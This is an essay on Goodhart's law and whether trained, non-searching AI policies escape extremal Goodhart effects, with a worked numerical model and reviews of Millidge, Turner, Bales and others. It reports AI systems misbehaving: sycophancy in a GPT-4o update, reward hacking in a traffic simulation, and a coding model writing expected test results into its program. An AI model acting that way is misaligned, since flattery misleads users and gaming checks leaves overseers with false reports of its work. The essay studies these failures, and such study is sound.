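# Do Heuristic Policies Resist Extremal Goodhart Effects?

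## Background: proxies, maximisers and heuristics

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. It is a standard topic in AI safety because engineers train many AI systems by scoring their behaviour, and the score usually stands in for something nobody can measure directly. The older and more familiar cases come from human institutions.

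The h-index is a proxy for the quality of a scientist's research. It is the largest number h for which h of her papers have at least h citations each. Universities and funding bodies want to reward good science but can't count it, so they count citations instead, and the h-index affects who gets hired, promoted and funded. Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, analysed millions of articles in four fields and found that the correlation between the index and scientific awards had substantially declined. They associate the decline with changing authorship patterns, and they could reduce it by dividing each paper's citations among its authors. Fire and Guestrin (2019), in *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics*, examined more than 120 million papers and report longer author lists, shorter papers, more self-citation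 and longer reference lists. Such trends can't prove that career pressure caused them, since large collaborations also have scientific reasons to exist, but they are roughly what one would expect if researchers had adapted to the measures used to judge them.

The goal, written V, is what the designer of such a system wants. The proxy, written U, is the measure used in its place. The two can differ even when the proxy is sensible. For example, New Zealand set its emergency departments a six-hour target for patients' stays. *Beyond Targets* points out that the aim was to prevent inappropriately long waits, not to give everyone a six-hour wait.

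### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 article on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. The regularity can collapse for more than one reason, and neither version specifies which.

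Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that Goodhart's law has at least four variants. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, set them out more formally. They define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse. In the simplest kind of optimisation they describe, someone accepts only those states of the world in which the proxy is at least c, and applies more pressure by raising c. MIRI's *New paper* repeats basketball examples that Garrabrant's readers suggested. In most of them, the goal is to find good players and the proxy is height.

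Regressional Goodhart, the mildest of the four types, occurs because selecting on a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Suppose the proxy U equals the goal V plus noise X. A case with a very high U probably has a high V, but it probably also has a high X, so V tends to fall short of U. If V and X are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same variance, the average V among cases with a given U is U/2. For example, height helps in basketball, but the best player at the time was only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not have been as good. This effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is fairly benign, because in the simple model the average V keeps rising with U, so the case with the highest proxy value is still the best bet.

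Extremal Goodhart is worse because pushing harder on the proxy can do active harm. As Manheim and Garrabrant explain, a proxy may track the goal under ordinary conditions, but extreme proxy values may arise under conditions so different that the relationship no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8'11". He reached that height because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. A basketball scout who extrapolated from ordinary players would have expected him to play very well, but the last few feet of height (U) reduced his ability to play (V). People who worry about powerful optimisers most often have this kind of failure in mind.

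Both of these can arise just from choosing among existing cases. Causal Goodhart arises when someone intervenes on the proxy but the goal does not change with it, because their correlation did not come from the proxy's effect on the goal. In MIRI's example, height is now the goal and basketball skill the proxy. A person who wants to be taller notices that the two are correlated and takes up basketball.

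Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party. Optimising a proxy gives other people a reason to attach their own aims to it. For example, players who hope for a professional contract may lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the possibly apocryphal story of the British authorities in colonial India, who paid a reward for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. The social scientist Donald Campbell had warned about this kind of behaviour in his own field. *Building less-flawed metrics* distinguishes his concern, participants who exploit a metric, from Goodhart's, a structural breakdown in what an economist can infer once the rules change.

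The kinds often occur together, and a real case may be hard to assign. The h-index plausibly suffers from at least two of them.

### Policies, and how reinforcement learning changes them

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions. A policy can be deterministic, with one action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each possible action in that state. A thermostat that turns on the heat below 19 degrees has a deterministic policy.

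A large language model has a stochastic policy. The state is the text so far, and the possible actions are all the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. The network assigns each token a probability, and a sampling step then draws one. For this reason, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats "model" and "policy" as interchangeable. The definition doesn't require a policy to have aims or make comparisons, so a lookup table would qualify.

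Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy using a numerical score called the reward. The system acts and receives a reward, and training makes actions that scored well more likely. In tasks with many steps, an action with a poor immediate reward may lead to states with high rewards later, so many algorithms also estimate the value of a state, which takes those later rewards into account. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* says that the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". This usage is normal in the field, but it hides the distinction that matters here, between the reward, which is a proxy (U), and what the designer wanted when she wrote it down (V).

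OpenAI encountered the difference in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company ordinarily has a language model respond to prompts, rates the responses according to several reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. For an update of GPT-4o, a model then in use in ChatGPT, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

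The checks before release were also proxies. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. OpenAI tentatively believes that several changes in the update combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up data. It does show training reinforcing whatever scored well, including flattery.

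The ratings shaped the model during training, but when the finished model answers a user, it need not calculate how many thumbs-up a reply would earn, or draft a hundred replies and pick the most popular. It may simply have learned to agree with people. A policy that scores highly and a policy that seeks high scores can behave identically for a long time, even though they choose actions in quite different ways.

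### Maximisers

A maximiser is a system that scores its options and takes the one with the highest score. This is the picture of rational choice in much of economics. In the version that the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon criticised, the chooser surveys all the alternatives, estimates the probability and utility of each possible outcome, calculates every alternative's expected utility, and selects the alternative with the highest. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, liken this chooser to a Laplacean Demon, a being with unlimited time, knowledge and computing power.

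A real maximiser takes the best of the options it manages to generate, judged by whatever score it has. Chess, for example, has an optimal sequence of moves, but neither a person nor a computer can find it because there is too much to calculate. If the score is an imperfect proxy, nothing besides the score steers the maximiser away from options where the proxy is wrong. A basketball scout who maximised height over everyone alive would sign the person most like Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, and a more thorough search would make him more likely to find that person.

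### Heuristics, and one of them step by step

Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues have spent decades developing a different account of how people and animals decide. They use "heuristic" to mean a simple rule that relies on a few cues, ignores other information, and works because it fits the environment where people or animals apply it. This is a more favourable sense of the word than the one Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made famous, in which heuristics mainly explain errors of judgement.

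Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, give the example of a baseball outfielder, who could in principle compute where the ball will land from its speed, angle and spin, the air resistance and the wind. Instead, when the ball is already high in the air, players fix their gaze on it, start running, and adjust their speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. This brings them to the spot where the ball comes down without their knowing beforehand where it is.

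Take-the-best is the rule these researchers have studied most closely. It judges which of two things is larger, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested it on the populations of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The cues are yes-or-no facts about a city, such as whether it has a football team in the top division. A cue's validity is the proportion of pairs in which the city with the feature is larger, among all pairs where only one city has it. The football cue has a validity of 87 per cent.

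A person using the rule who has heard of only one of the two cities picks that one. If she has heard of neither, she guesses. If she knows both, she checks both cities on the cue with the highest validity. If only one city has the feature, she stops and picks that city. If the cue doesn't separate them, she moves on to the next cue, and if she runs out of cues, she guesses.

The data for three cities, with the cues in order of validity, look like this.

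| Cue | Validity | Bremen | Duisburg | Hannover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no | no |
| Former exposition site | .91 | no | no | yes |
| Top-division football team | .87 | yes | no | no |
| On the Intercity rail line | .78 | yes | yes | yes |
| State capital | .77 | yes | no | yes |
| One-letter licence plate | .75 | no | no | yes |
| University | .71 | yes | yes | yes |
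| In the industrial belt | .56 | no | yes | no |
| Formerly in East Germany | .51 | no | no | no |
| Population | | 551,219 | 535,447 | 513,010 |

The first two cues do not help in comparing Bremen and Duisburg, because neither is the national capital and neither was an exposition site. Bremen has a football team and Duisburg has none, so the search ends with the answer "Bremen", which is correct. Someone following the rule never checks whether Duisburg is in the industrial belt, which might have counted in its favour.

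With Bremen and Hannover the rule goes wrong. The second cue already separates them, since Hannover was an exposition site, and the answer is "Hannover", although Bremen is larger by some 38,000 people. Bremen's football team can't reverse the verdict, because take-the-best never weighs one cue against another. (Counting up all the cues would not have rescued the answer in this case: Hannover has five positive entries and Bremen four.)

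A highly valid cue can still be of little use. The national-capital cue is never wrong, but it separates two cities only when one of them is Berlin, which happens in about 2 per cent of the pairs.

### Satisficing and ecological rationality

Take-the-best limits the number of cues a person looks up, much as Simon's earlier rule, satisficing (a blend of "satisfying" and "sufficing"), limits the number of options she examines. A person looking for a house sets an aspiration level, views houses one after another, and buys the first that meets the level. She may adjust the level as she learns what is on the market. She doesn't know whether the next house would have been better, and the rule doesn't require her to find out. Gigerenzer and Goldstein note the close parallel with take-the-best, in which the search ends at the first cue that separates the two alternatives.

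Heuristics and maximising overlap more than these examples suggest. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite the peahen, which looks at only three or four of the peacocks on display and chooses the one with the most eyespots. Her rule is a heuristic because it ignores most of the males and most of their features, but it also maximises a single proxy over a short list.

On this view, a heuristic is good or bad relative to the environment in which someone uses it, an idea Gigerenzer and his colleagues call ecological rationality. Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, in which one blade is the structure of the task and the other is the computational capacity of whoever faces it. Looking at one blade alone won't explain how the scissors cut. The gaze heuristic, in the simple form given above, suits a ball that is already high up. The 87 per cent validity of the football cue holds for large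 German cities around 1990 and may not carry over to villages, or to Brazil.

Some AI researchers think that trained neural networks are closer to the outfielder than to the Laplacean Demon. If they are right, this could matter a good deal for Goodhart's law, because take-the-best never ranks every available option by U and picks the top one, which is the step that leads the scout to Wadlow. However, a football team is itself only a proxy for population, and a town could acquire one without gaining residents. Reinforcement training also keeps the rules that were associated with high scores. It is therefore unclear whether a policy made of such rules escapes the failure that threatens a maximiser.

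## What extremal Goodhart is, with a worked example

In extremal Goodhart, as Manheim and Garrabrant define it, selection on the proxy "pushes the state distribution into a region where old relationships no longer hold". The optimisation itself has to produce the extreme value. One of Garrabrant's examples is the human taste for sugar. Early humans found little of it, and those who ate more were better fed, so sweetness was a decent guide to what was good for them. Their descendants learned to make as much sugar as they liked and ate past the point where more was healthy. If a plant disease had made sweet fruit poisonous, the proxy would also have failed, but the pursuit of sugar wouldn't have caused the failure, so it wouldn't count as a Goodhart effect.

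Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In the first, model insufficiency, the designer's model of the relationship is too simple. She may fit a straight line because the curve is nearly straight where her data lie, and selection then moves the system to where the curvature matters. In the second, a change in regime, her model may be exactly right up to some boundary, beyond which a different process takes over. For example, a gauge may systematically under-read winds stronger than it was built for, so the relationship between measured wind speed and damage changes above that strength. Robert Wadlow's height is probably another example, since it resulted from a pituitary disorder rather than ordinary growth.

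Garrabrant also gave a mathematical example. He draws pairs (U, V) from a two-dimensional normal distribution in which U and V are positively correlated, and discards every pair outside a circle around the origin. The circle represents the limits of what is possible. He then samples k of the remaining pairs and keeps the one with the highest U.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8, both quantities have a standard deviation of 1, and the circle has radius 5. A point with U = 3 typically has V around 2.4, and at first, larger samples find points with higher U and higher V. But the trend line meets the circle at about U = 3.9 and V = 3.1. Beyond that, the circle limits V to 2.2 when U is 4.5, to 1.0 when U is 4.9, and to 0 when U is 5. Fewer than one point in 20,000 lies past U = 3.9, so these points barely affect the overall correlation, and someone who had sampled a few thousand points would have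 no warning of the drop. As k grows without limit, the chosen point approaches U = 5 and V = 0. The average V of all the points is also 0, so the search ends up doing no better than a random pick.

With regressional Goodhart, the option with the largest proxy value is still the best choice if the noise is well behaved, and the remedy is a more accurate measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough, optimising the proxy harder can become useless or harmful. With extremal Goodhart, the option with the largest proxy value can be among the worst available, and the optimiser would do better to stop earlier.

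### The checked range and the visited range

Whether a proxy value counts as extreme depends on the range it is compared with. The checked range is the set of situations in which the designer saw the proxy agree with the goal. The visited range is the set of situations the policy met during training, and it may be much wider. For example, an engineer might read two hundred replies from a chatbot, find that users' ratings agree with her own judgement, and then train the chatbot on ratings of millions of replies. Many of those will be unlike any she read. They are outside the checked range but inside the visited range, so the policy has plenty of practice with them, but nobody knows whether their ratings still reflect their quality.

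Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, formalise something close to the checked range. They count U as a proxy for V if the two correlate across the states and actions visited by a base policy, which is the policy before optimisation. In states and actions that the base policy rarely or never visits, U and V may differ by any amount. They define reward hacking as optimisation of such a proxy that leaves V lower than under the base policy.

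One of their cases is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human ones. The designer wants short commutes and rewards average speed. As long as the autonomous cars drive roughly as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When the researchers trained the cars to maximise the speed reward, the correlation no longer held and commutes became longer than before. The definition differs slightly from a checked range, because a designer may have looked at only part of what the base policy does.

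Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that even a thorough check of a proxy does not, in general, rule out disaster. Their simplest example is a railway junction where a controller sets two switches for two approaching trains. People value the four possible settings at 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (one train turns), and 0 (both turn and collide). A proxy could match these values exactly on the first three settings but give the collision a value of 1. A designer who checked only those three would find perfect agreement, but a controller that maximised the proxy would choose the collision.

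The general version concerns a continuous world and continuous value functions. The designer samples states and confirms that the proxy and the goal rarely differ by more than a small tolerance. However strict she makes this test, some proxy passes it and still has its maximum at the worst possible state. Cross and colleagues construct one, roughly, by taking the goal and adding a spike at its lowest point, thin enough for the sampling to miss. They acknowledge that such a proxy is unnatural, and they prove only that it exists. Estimating how likely training is to produce anything like it would require assumptions about which proxies training tends to produce.

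### A model with numbers

A small model makes it possible to calculate how much harm a maximiser does and to compare it with a system that stops early. Each option has a proxy value u, which follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Low values are therefore common and high ones rare: the chance that u exceeds some number x is e^(−x), which is 5 per cent for x = 3 and 0.25 per cent for x = 6. The goal value of an option is

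V = u − u²/6.

The options could be possible replies to a user, with u measuring how warmly each reply agrees with her. Some warmth is helpful, but a reply that endorses everything she says does harm. V rises to its peak of 1.5 at u = 3, falls back to zero at u = 6, and is negative after that. The numbers are made up, and the curve is about the simplest one that goes up and then down.

This is extremal Goodhart by model insufficiency. At u = 0.5 the squared term removes only 8 per cent of the value, so a designer who looked at small values would reasonably conclude that V is roughly u. Even over all possible options, the correlation between U and V is 0.71. If the designer had checked values up to 3, she would have covered 95 per cent of the options, and the goal V would have increased with the proxy U throughout that range.

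A maximiser looks at n options and takes the one with the highest u. To find how high that is on average, put the n values in order from lowest to highest. The lowest averages 1/n. The exponential distribution is memoryless, a property that El-Mhamdi and Hoang also use: a value that has already passed some level exceeds it by 1 on average, whatever the level. The n − 1 remaining values therefore start afresh from the lowest one, and the next gap averages 1/(n − 1). The gaps continue in this way up to the last, which averages 1. The average highest value is then

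H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

and its variance is S = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n². Since the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, the maximiser's expected goal value is

H − (H² + S)/6.

For ten options, H is 2.93 and S is 1.55, which gives 2.93 − (8.58 + 1.55)/6 = 1.24. The table shows how this value changes with the number of options. For comparison, one column shows what the same choices would be worth if the goal averaged half the proxy at every level, as in the standard case of regressional Goodhart.

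| How the system chooses | Average u of its choice | Expected V if V averaged u/2 | Expected V with V = u − u²/6 | Chance that V is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the only option | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.2% |
| Highest of 10 | 2.93 | 1.46 | 1.24 | 2% |
| Highest of 100 | 5.19 | 2.59 | 0.43 | 22% |
| Highest of 1,000 | 7.49 | 3.74 | −2.13 | 92% |
| First above 2 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 2% |

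A longer search always raises the expected value in the regressional column, but in the extremal column it does so only up to ten options. Adding an nth option there changes the expected value by (1 − H/3)/n, which turns negative once H passes 3, at the eleventh option. With more than 70 options, the maximiser does worse than someone who picks at random, so if random picking is the base policy, this is reward hacking in the sense of Laidlaw and colleagues. With 170 options, the expected value is slightly below zero. The maximiser is no less competent with more options, since it keeps finding higher values of u, as intended.

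The last row of the table describes a satisficer that examines options one at a time and takes the first with u above 2. Because the distribution is memoryless, the chosen option's u exceeds 2 by 1 on average, giving u a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. The expected goal value is therefore 3 − (9 + 1)/6 = 1.33. This value is the same for a satisficer with a million options as for one with fifty, regardless of what lies at the far end of the list.

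The satisficer needs at least one option above 2. With ten options, there is a 23 per cent chance that there are none. If the satisficer then takes nothing and scores zero, its average over all sets of ten is only 1.02, below the maximiser's 1.24. With a hundred options, the chance of finding none is less than one in a million.

The satisficer also makes some choices beyond the checked range. If that range ends at u = 3, about 37 per cent of them are past that point. Few are far past it, though, and V falls slowly just after its peak.

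Two assumptions help the satisficer a great deal. One is that the threshold is set well. For a threshold t, the expected goal value is (4 + 4t − t²)/6, which is highest at t = 2. At t = 4 it is 0.67, no better than a random pick, and at t = 6 it is −1.33. A designer who has seen only small values of u, and believes that V is roughly u, has no reason to prefer a threshold of 2 to one of 6. To set it well, she needs some idea of where the proxy stops working, which someone facing extremal Goodhart usually lacks.

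The other assumption is that the supply of options stays the same. Suppose it changes so that u averages 3 instead of 1. The satisficer still takes the first option above 2, but that option's u now averages 5, with a variance of 9, so its expected goal value is 5 − (25 + 9)/6 = −0.67. The options the satisficer meets first have become more extreme, and its rule has no upper limit, so the result is worse even though it hasn't searched any harder.

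### Proxies that leave something out

The model assumes that high values of the proxy do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, derive the harm from scarcity. Their example is a platform that ranks posts for its users. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and V is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four quantities can't add up to more than 100. The designer's proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. They found that as the system optimises the proxy, V rises at first, then levels off and quickly falls. V eventually drops below its starting level whichever two quantities the designer chooses.

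Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose none of the quantities can go below zero, and the platform starts with revenue and engagement at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. The squares add up to 80, which is below the limit, so revenue and engagement can both rise to 3.7 without lowering diversity or well-being. The total is now 19.5. Raising the proxy further requires lowering diversity or well-being. The proxy reaches its maximum when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each and the other two are at zero, which brings the total down to 14.1.

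The general result requires several conditions. V must be continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any attribute is better if nothing else changes. The cost function that determines which states are feasible must also be continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute must have a lower bound. The proxy must be continuous, omit at least one attribute and strictly increase in those it includes. Finally, the optimiser must continue until the proxy approaches its highest attainable value, or grows without limit if there is no such value.

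Under these conditions, if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower one of them slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This needn't be a disaster, since the floors may be acceptable. For the stronger theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that, for any level of V, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set, even if one ignores the floors. Roughly, a big enough change in any direction either breaks the resource constraint or makes the world bad. Then, for any level of V, however low, optimising the proxy eventually drives V to that level or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The added condition is also necessary for this result. It holds, for instance, when costs and benefits add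 up separately across attributes, the cost of adding more of any attribute never approaches zero, and the benefit of each attribute relative to its cost falls towards zero as its amount grows.

The theorem depends heavily on the cost function. If increasing any attribute always raises the cost, then once the slack is gone, no attribute can improve without another getting worse, so it isn't very surprising that an omitted attribute declines as the others improve. In reality, improving one thing people care about sometimes improves another.

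In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the added condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the floors may prevent the harm. In his example, the goal V is happiness plus beauty, the proxy is happiness alone, and neither happiness nor beauty can go below zero. Maximising happiness takes it to about 4.25 and beauty to zero. If both start at 3, V falls from 6 to 4.25, but if both start at 2, V rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. The condition is too strong because it excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get. The same goal could be squeezed onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states. Maximising happiness would then do the same kind of damage, but the condition would no longer hold.

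Floors would matter in the numerical model too. The formula u − u²/6 can be read as a measured benefit u minus an unmeasured harm u²/6. If this harm could never exceed 1.5, the level it reaches at u = 3, then V would be u − 1.5 for larger u, and the maximiser's expected V with a thousand options would be about 6 instead of −2.13. The maximiser's results therefore depend on harm that keeps growing as the proxy rises.

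Adding the missing attributes to the proxy doesn't fully solve the problem, because the proxy may still weigh them wrongly. Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant whose automated manager, like its owners, cares about both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. With a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. Some proxies that increase in both quantities are still highest when the kitchen makes as many cheap meals as it can and satisfaction falls to zero. More generally, when the possible states are bounded, optimizing a proxy that increases in every attribute can reduce V to a given level if and only if V is that low in some efficient state, meaning one where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. Like the spike example, this shows that such proxies exist but not how common they are.

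Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the optimiser as a black box, so their theorem covers any method that pushes the proxy towards its highest attainable value, but not a satisficer, which stops long before that. They also prove that if the proxy includes the attributes that currently add most to V per unit of resources, and the optimiser wastes no resources, then every gain in the proxy is also a gain in V within some region around the starting state. The size of that region depends on how quickly the attributes' resource requirements and contributions to V change as the system moves away from the start, which the designer may not know.

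## The optimistic argument, premise by premise

Some researchers doubt that a trained neural network pushes its proxy towards the highest attainable value, as the optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does. Their argument is set out in numbered steps below.

1. A trained policy consists of rules that particular contexts trigger, and it does not search for the option with the highest proxy value.
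2. A policy that does not search does not bring about situations in which the proxy lies far beyond familiar values.
3. At familiar values, the proxy and the goal go together.

Therefore, a trained policy avoids extremal Goodhart.

This argument is a reconstruction, based mostly on the work of Beren Millidge and Alex Turner, and neither would accept it as it stands. Millidge holds a qualified version of premise 1 and supplies the main reason to believe premise 2. Turner agrees that policies consist of context-triggered rules, but the agents he describes also plan, so he needs a different reason to think they will avoid extremes. Neither argues at any length for premise 3, which the conclusion depends on.

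### Searching for an answer and having learned one

Millidge drew his distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture. A direct optimiser works out its answer when it is given the problem. For instance, a chess program with tree search explores possible moves and replies from the current position, compares the resulting positions, and plays the best move it has found. An amortised optimiser has already used many problems with good answers to learn a function that goes straight from problem to answer. It is called amortised because collecting the examples and fitting the function takes a lot of work, but each later use takes little.

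In symbols, let x be a situation, a an action, and U(x, a) the proxy value of taking that action in that situation. A direct optimiser computes

a(x) = the action a with the highest U(x, a)

afresh for every x. For an amortised policy, training picks parameters φ so that f(x; φ) comes as close as possible, on average, to the good answers in the training data. When a new x arrives, the policy outputs f(x; φ) and never evaluates U.

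Reinforcement learning includes both kinds. Planning methods compare actions by their predicted reward before acting, while policy-gradient methods use the reward only during training, to adjust the policy.

With unlimited computing power, the direct optimiser would find the action with the highest U, however strange, while the amortised one would become an ideal predictor of the answers its training data were likely to contain. Millidge gives the example of asking a future language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to align AI. The internet of 2022 contains people's guesses about what such a book might say, but not the book itself, so a better model of that text would produce more convincing guesses.

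Millidge thought advanced AI would most likely be a hybrid, mainly amortised but with some search or planning, though he said he was highly uncertain. The Go-playing program AlphaGo combined the two approaches, using learned networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions and running a tree search on top. People also do both. They act on habit in familiar tasks and plan when a task is new and they have the energy.

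He also allowed that a network might learn to search internally, because searching is the best way to get the right answer to some problems. He thought this would be hard within a single pass through the network, which has a fixed number of steps and no loops, but easier across many passes, when a language model writes down intermediate steps and reads them back. He described this practice, known as chain of thought, as a very basic form of planning. Developers have since made it a routine part of language models, so the exception matters more than it did in 2022.

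Several readers thought he had treated these exceptions too lightly. One objected that nobody knows what architecture a search requires, and that language models imitate goal-directed people well enough to suggest they do something close to search internally. Another replied that rules learned from so much data could produce the same behaviour without search. Whether the networks are searching is partly an empirical question.

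Users can add search to a network that contains none. AutoGPT, for example, is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to pursue a goal. A simpler method is to sample many replies, score each one, and keep the highest. In the numerical model of the previous section, a policy whose replies have an average u of 1 is harmless on its own, but if someone keeps the warmest of a thousand replies, the expected goal value is −2.13. Premise 1 can therefore be false of a system even when it is true of the policy inside it.

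The most serious complaint was that Millidge had described optimisation too weak to matter. The critic argued that developers want AI that solves problems nobody has solved before, which gives them a reason to build systems that search. One participant countered that long-range planning is harder than critics assume, because small errors in predicting the future grow quickly, so practical controllers keep replanning as new information arrives. That is a reason to doubt that unlimited search will ever be practical, but it doesn't show that searches will stay short enough to be safe. In the numerical model, a search over 170 options already makes the expected goal value negative.

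### What reward does to a policy

Turner bases his support for premise 1 on his account of reinforcement learning. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he called objective maximisation an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the kinds of alignment people want. He said a maximiser takes a global view, considering the range of outcomes it could bring about and working out which is best. In 2022, writing as TurnTrout, he argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we shouldn't expect reinforcement learning to produce agents that pursue reward for its own sake.

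When someone enjoys eating pizza with friends, her brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "if the slice is near my mouth, take a bite". These need not include thoughts about reward. Similarly, if a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever rules the robot was using to find and move rubbish. The robot may later learn that the button produces reward, but by then its decisions depend on rubbish, and it has no particular reason to want the button pressed. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

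Turner rejects the objection that selecting policies for high reward should produce policies that aim for high reward, because evolution selected animals for reproductive success without producing animals that aim for reproductive success as such. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours aiming for red objects as much as aiming for reward.

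He also considers theorems proving that certain learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward if the agent tries everything often enough. He points out that if these theorems applied to people, anyone would end up crossing the world to take cocaine, as long as the drug was rewarding enough. Real agents avoid some experiments because of what they already value.

A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradients. Turner expects similar conclusions for many planning systems, and suspects that the key factor is how much of a system's computation is search done when it makes a decision. Critics thought the restriction damaged the argument. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Other critics complained that Turner had discussed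 systems such as AlphaZero, which combines learning with tree search, only in a footnote, although they are among the more interesting cases.

Part of this dispute is about words. *Two notions of a goal* separates learning, in which feedback changes an agent's dispositions, from acting, in which the agent uses them. If training stops before release, the released agent only acts. A training algorithm can thus optimise reward while the policy it produces pursues something else. But agents that keep learning after release do both, so the reward would continue to shape what they pursue.

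Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he thought an agent would acquire its main values before it knew anything about reward, as children do. In a note from 2025 he concedes that language models have already learned the concept of reward from their reading when reinforcement learning begins, and that training on human feedback may well strengthen thoughts about reward. In a later defence of the essay, he judges reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because of this mistake. He adds that models may have learned the stereotype of the clever AI that always pursues its reward, and that developers could easily train a model to prioritise reward if they wanted to. He still predicts that standard training won't produce a reward optimiser spontaneously. He says it would count against him if someone published a demonstration of a trained system that tries to influence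 the reward signal itself and chooses reward over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks.

The same defence separates reward optimisation from specification gaming, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. For example, a coding model might write the expected test results into its program instead of making the program work. Turner says that specification gaming happens often and that his essay was never about it. He is probably right that the two are different, but extremal Goodhart can occur whether or not a high score is the policy's goal. If reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, it will strengthen an exploit as readily as a real solution, so the policy could learn many exploits even if Turner's thesis is correct.

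### The philosophical dispute over maximisers

Philosophers have approached premise 1 from the other direction, asking whether advanced AI systems would have to be maximisers. Neth treats these systems as utility maximisers in his analysis of proxies. He notes that this is controversial, citing the philosopher Adam Bales, but sets the question aside.

The argument that Bales criticises begins with circular preferences. Suppose someone prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. If she starts with an apple, she will pay a penny for each swap and end up with an apple again, three pennies poorer. According to a well-known theorem, anyone whose preferences satisfy four conditions, one of which rules out such circles, behaves as if she were maximising expected utility. According to the argument, violating any of the four exposes an agent to guaranteed losses,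 and capable AI systems would avoid these losses, so they would behave like maximisers.

Bales rejects each step. Nobody has shown that violating continuity, one of the conditions, leads to a guaranteed loss. The closest result concerns an agent that would pay a fixed price to avoid an arbitrarily small risk of something terrible, which may be odd but isn't a guaranteed loss.

He also doubts that satisfying all four conditions would be worth the effort for capable systems. Company boards vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences even when no individual member has them, yet companies survive. People usually exploit each other through false information, superior knowledge or threats, and consistent preferences offer little protection against these. Exact maximisation over a detailed picture of the world would also take an infeasible amount of computation.

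Finally, we would learn very little from the conclusion, because any behaviour counts as maximising under a suitable utility function. The woman with the fruit could still be maximising if she values a banana now above an apple now, a carrot in a minute above a banana in a minute, and so on.

Bales does expect pressure for competence to push AI systems somewhat towards approximating a maximiser, especially in situations they meet often. His criticism removes one reason to reject premise 1 but gives no positive reason to accept it, because he considers how systems behave and leaves open how they work inside. Judged only by behaviour, even take-the-best, which stops at the first useful cue, maximises some utility function. Consistency also doesn't settle whether a system is safe. As Neth points out, an AI system could satisfy all the consistency conditions and still kill everyone, since they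 place no limits on what it values.

### Does a policy without search stay near familiar values?

Millidge supports something like premise 2 by arguing that neural networks generalise only so far from their training data. In a new situation, he writes, an amortised policy's behaviour "is likely to concentrate around previous behaviour". A planner with enough computing power has no such limit, and may do things unlike anything it did before. He adds that if the training data make unsafe outcomes improbable, more computing power should make an amortised system safer, because the system will model the data more accurately. The main remaining risk would be misgeneralisation, in which the system wrongly treats some dangerous behaviour as likely.

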